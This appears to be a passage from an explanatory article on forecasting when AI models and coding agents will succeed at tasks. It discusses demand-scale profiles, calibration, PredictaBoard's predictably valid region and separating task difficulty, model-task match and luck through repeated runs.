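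The model scores slightly lower on GPQA, a set of science questions, than on the easy version of OlymMATH (59.1% against 61.8%). GPQA demands less reasoning, so a score for reasoning alone would predict the opposite order. The study attributes the lower result to GPQA's high demands for scientific knowledge.

The 15 models also have different strengths. Larger models have more knowledge, while models trained to reason at length do better at logic and at identifying relevant information, even when they are small. Two models with the same overall score could therefore suit different questions.

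The predictor's AUC fell from 0.84 on familiar tasks to 0.75 on new benchmarks, but the predictor stayed better calibrated than a language model fine-tuned to predict success. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports calibration errors of 0.01 on familiar tasks, 0.02 on new tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12 for the fine-tuned model.

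These results are weaker evidence for match than they appear. A predictor for one model can reach a high AUC by recognising questions that are hard for every model. Six of the scales predicted about as well as all of them, so much of the information in the full profile overlaps. A direct test would compare two predictors' forecasts for the same models, with one predictor given a single difficulty score for each question and the other given the full set of ratings.

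The study didn't test agents, but *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) extends its method to them. The paper profiles an agent on rated benchmark questions, then combines the profile with experts' judgments of how much each capability matters for a workplace task. The resulting suitability score reflects how strong the agent is in the capabilities that matter most, but not whether it meets the level the task demands, so the engineer couldn't use it as a probability of success.

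### How many tasks a forecast can clear

An engineer who needs near-certain success may care less about the AUC than about how many bugs she can safely hand over. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) measures this by pairing a model with a predictor of its success. The user accepts the tasks with the highest predicted chance of success and rejects the rest. The "predictably valid region" is the largest share of tasks the user can accept while keeping their failure rate within a chosen limit.

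Suppose the limit is 20% for the twenty bugs in the first example. Ben can accept the ten bugs he put at 90%, of which the agent fixes nine, so his region is 50%. Ann's is zero, because she can't separate the bugs and the agent fails on 40% of them. Carla's is also 50%, because the measure depends only on the order of the forecasts. A less accurate agent with recognisable failures can have a larger region than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably.

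Pacchiardi and colleagues paired each of 41 language models with each of 12 simple predictors that read only the text of the question, making 492 pairs. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, most predictors did little better or worse than guessing, and the best had AUCs near 0.7. At a failure limit of 20%, the best pairs could accept a good share of the questions, which is unsurprising because the strongest model already answered 75% correctly. The share fell sharply at a limit of 10% and was close to zero for every pair at limits below 5%. The shares were smaller still on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning questions that the predictors had not seen in training, and different pairs performed best.

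The text-based predictor in the demand-scales study had an AUC of 0.81 on familiar tasks from 20 benchmarks. The lower figures on MMLU-Pro, a single benchmark, suggest that much of that 0.81 came from telling the benchmarks apart, although the two studies used different models and embeddings. The engineer's bugs all come from one project, so her case is more like the MMLU-Pro test.

Chance limits how many tasks can be accepted for delegation, however good the predictor is. Of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon, even a perfect forecaster who tolerated no failures could accept only about a third.

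### The data that would separate the three

To measure shared difficulty, match and luck, researchers need several agents to attempt the same tasks more than once each. Most leaderboards don't include repeated runs. Hardy and colleagues could estimate how well a task suited a model by comparing the model's results on that task in different scaffolds. But they rarely had two runs of the same model in the same scaffold on the same task, so they could not separate luck from how well a task suited a particular combination of model and scaffold.

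Some existing data suit this calculation, such as CWE-bench, where eleven agents each attempted every task four times. The calculation needs three averages: how often each agent succeeds, how often two of its runs on the same task both succeed, and how often runs by two different agents on the same task both succeed. Running the same models in several scaffolds would also show how much of the match between agent and task comes from the model and how much from the scaffold.

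The simple calculation suits agents that are about equally strong. Suppose a strong agent always fixes the easiest 90% of bugs, and a weak one always fixes the easiest 10%. The difficulty ranking is the same for both, but the simple calculation would attribute most of the variance to match. When abilities differ widely, it is better to fit the model on the log-odds scale, as Hardy and colleagues did.

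With only one agent, the engineer can't separate match from shared difficulty, but she can measure luck by running the agent twice on each of her old bugs. The best possible Brier score is half the share of bugs on which the two runs disagree. If they disagree on 8 of 40 bugs, the estimate is 0.10, with a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.16. If her own forecasts for those bugs score 0.20, they are probably missing something predictable about the bugs.
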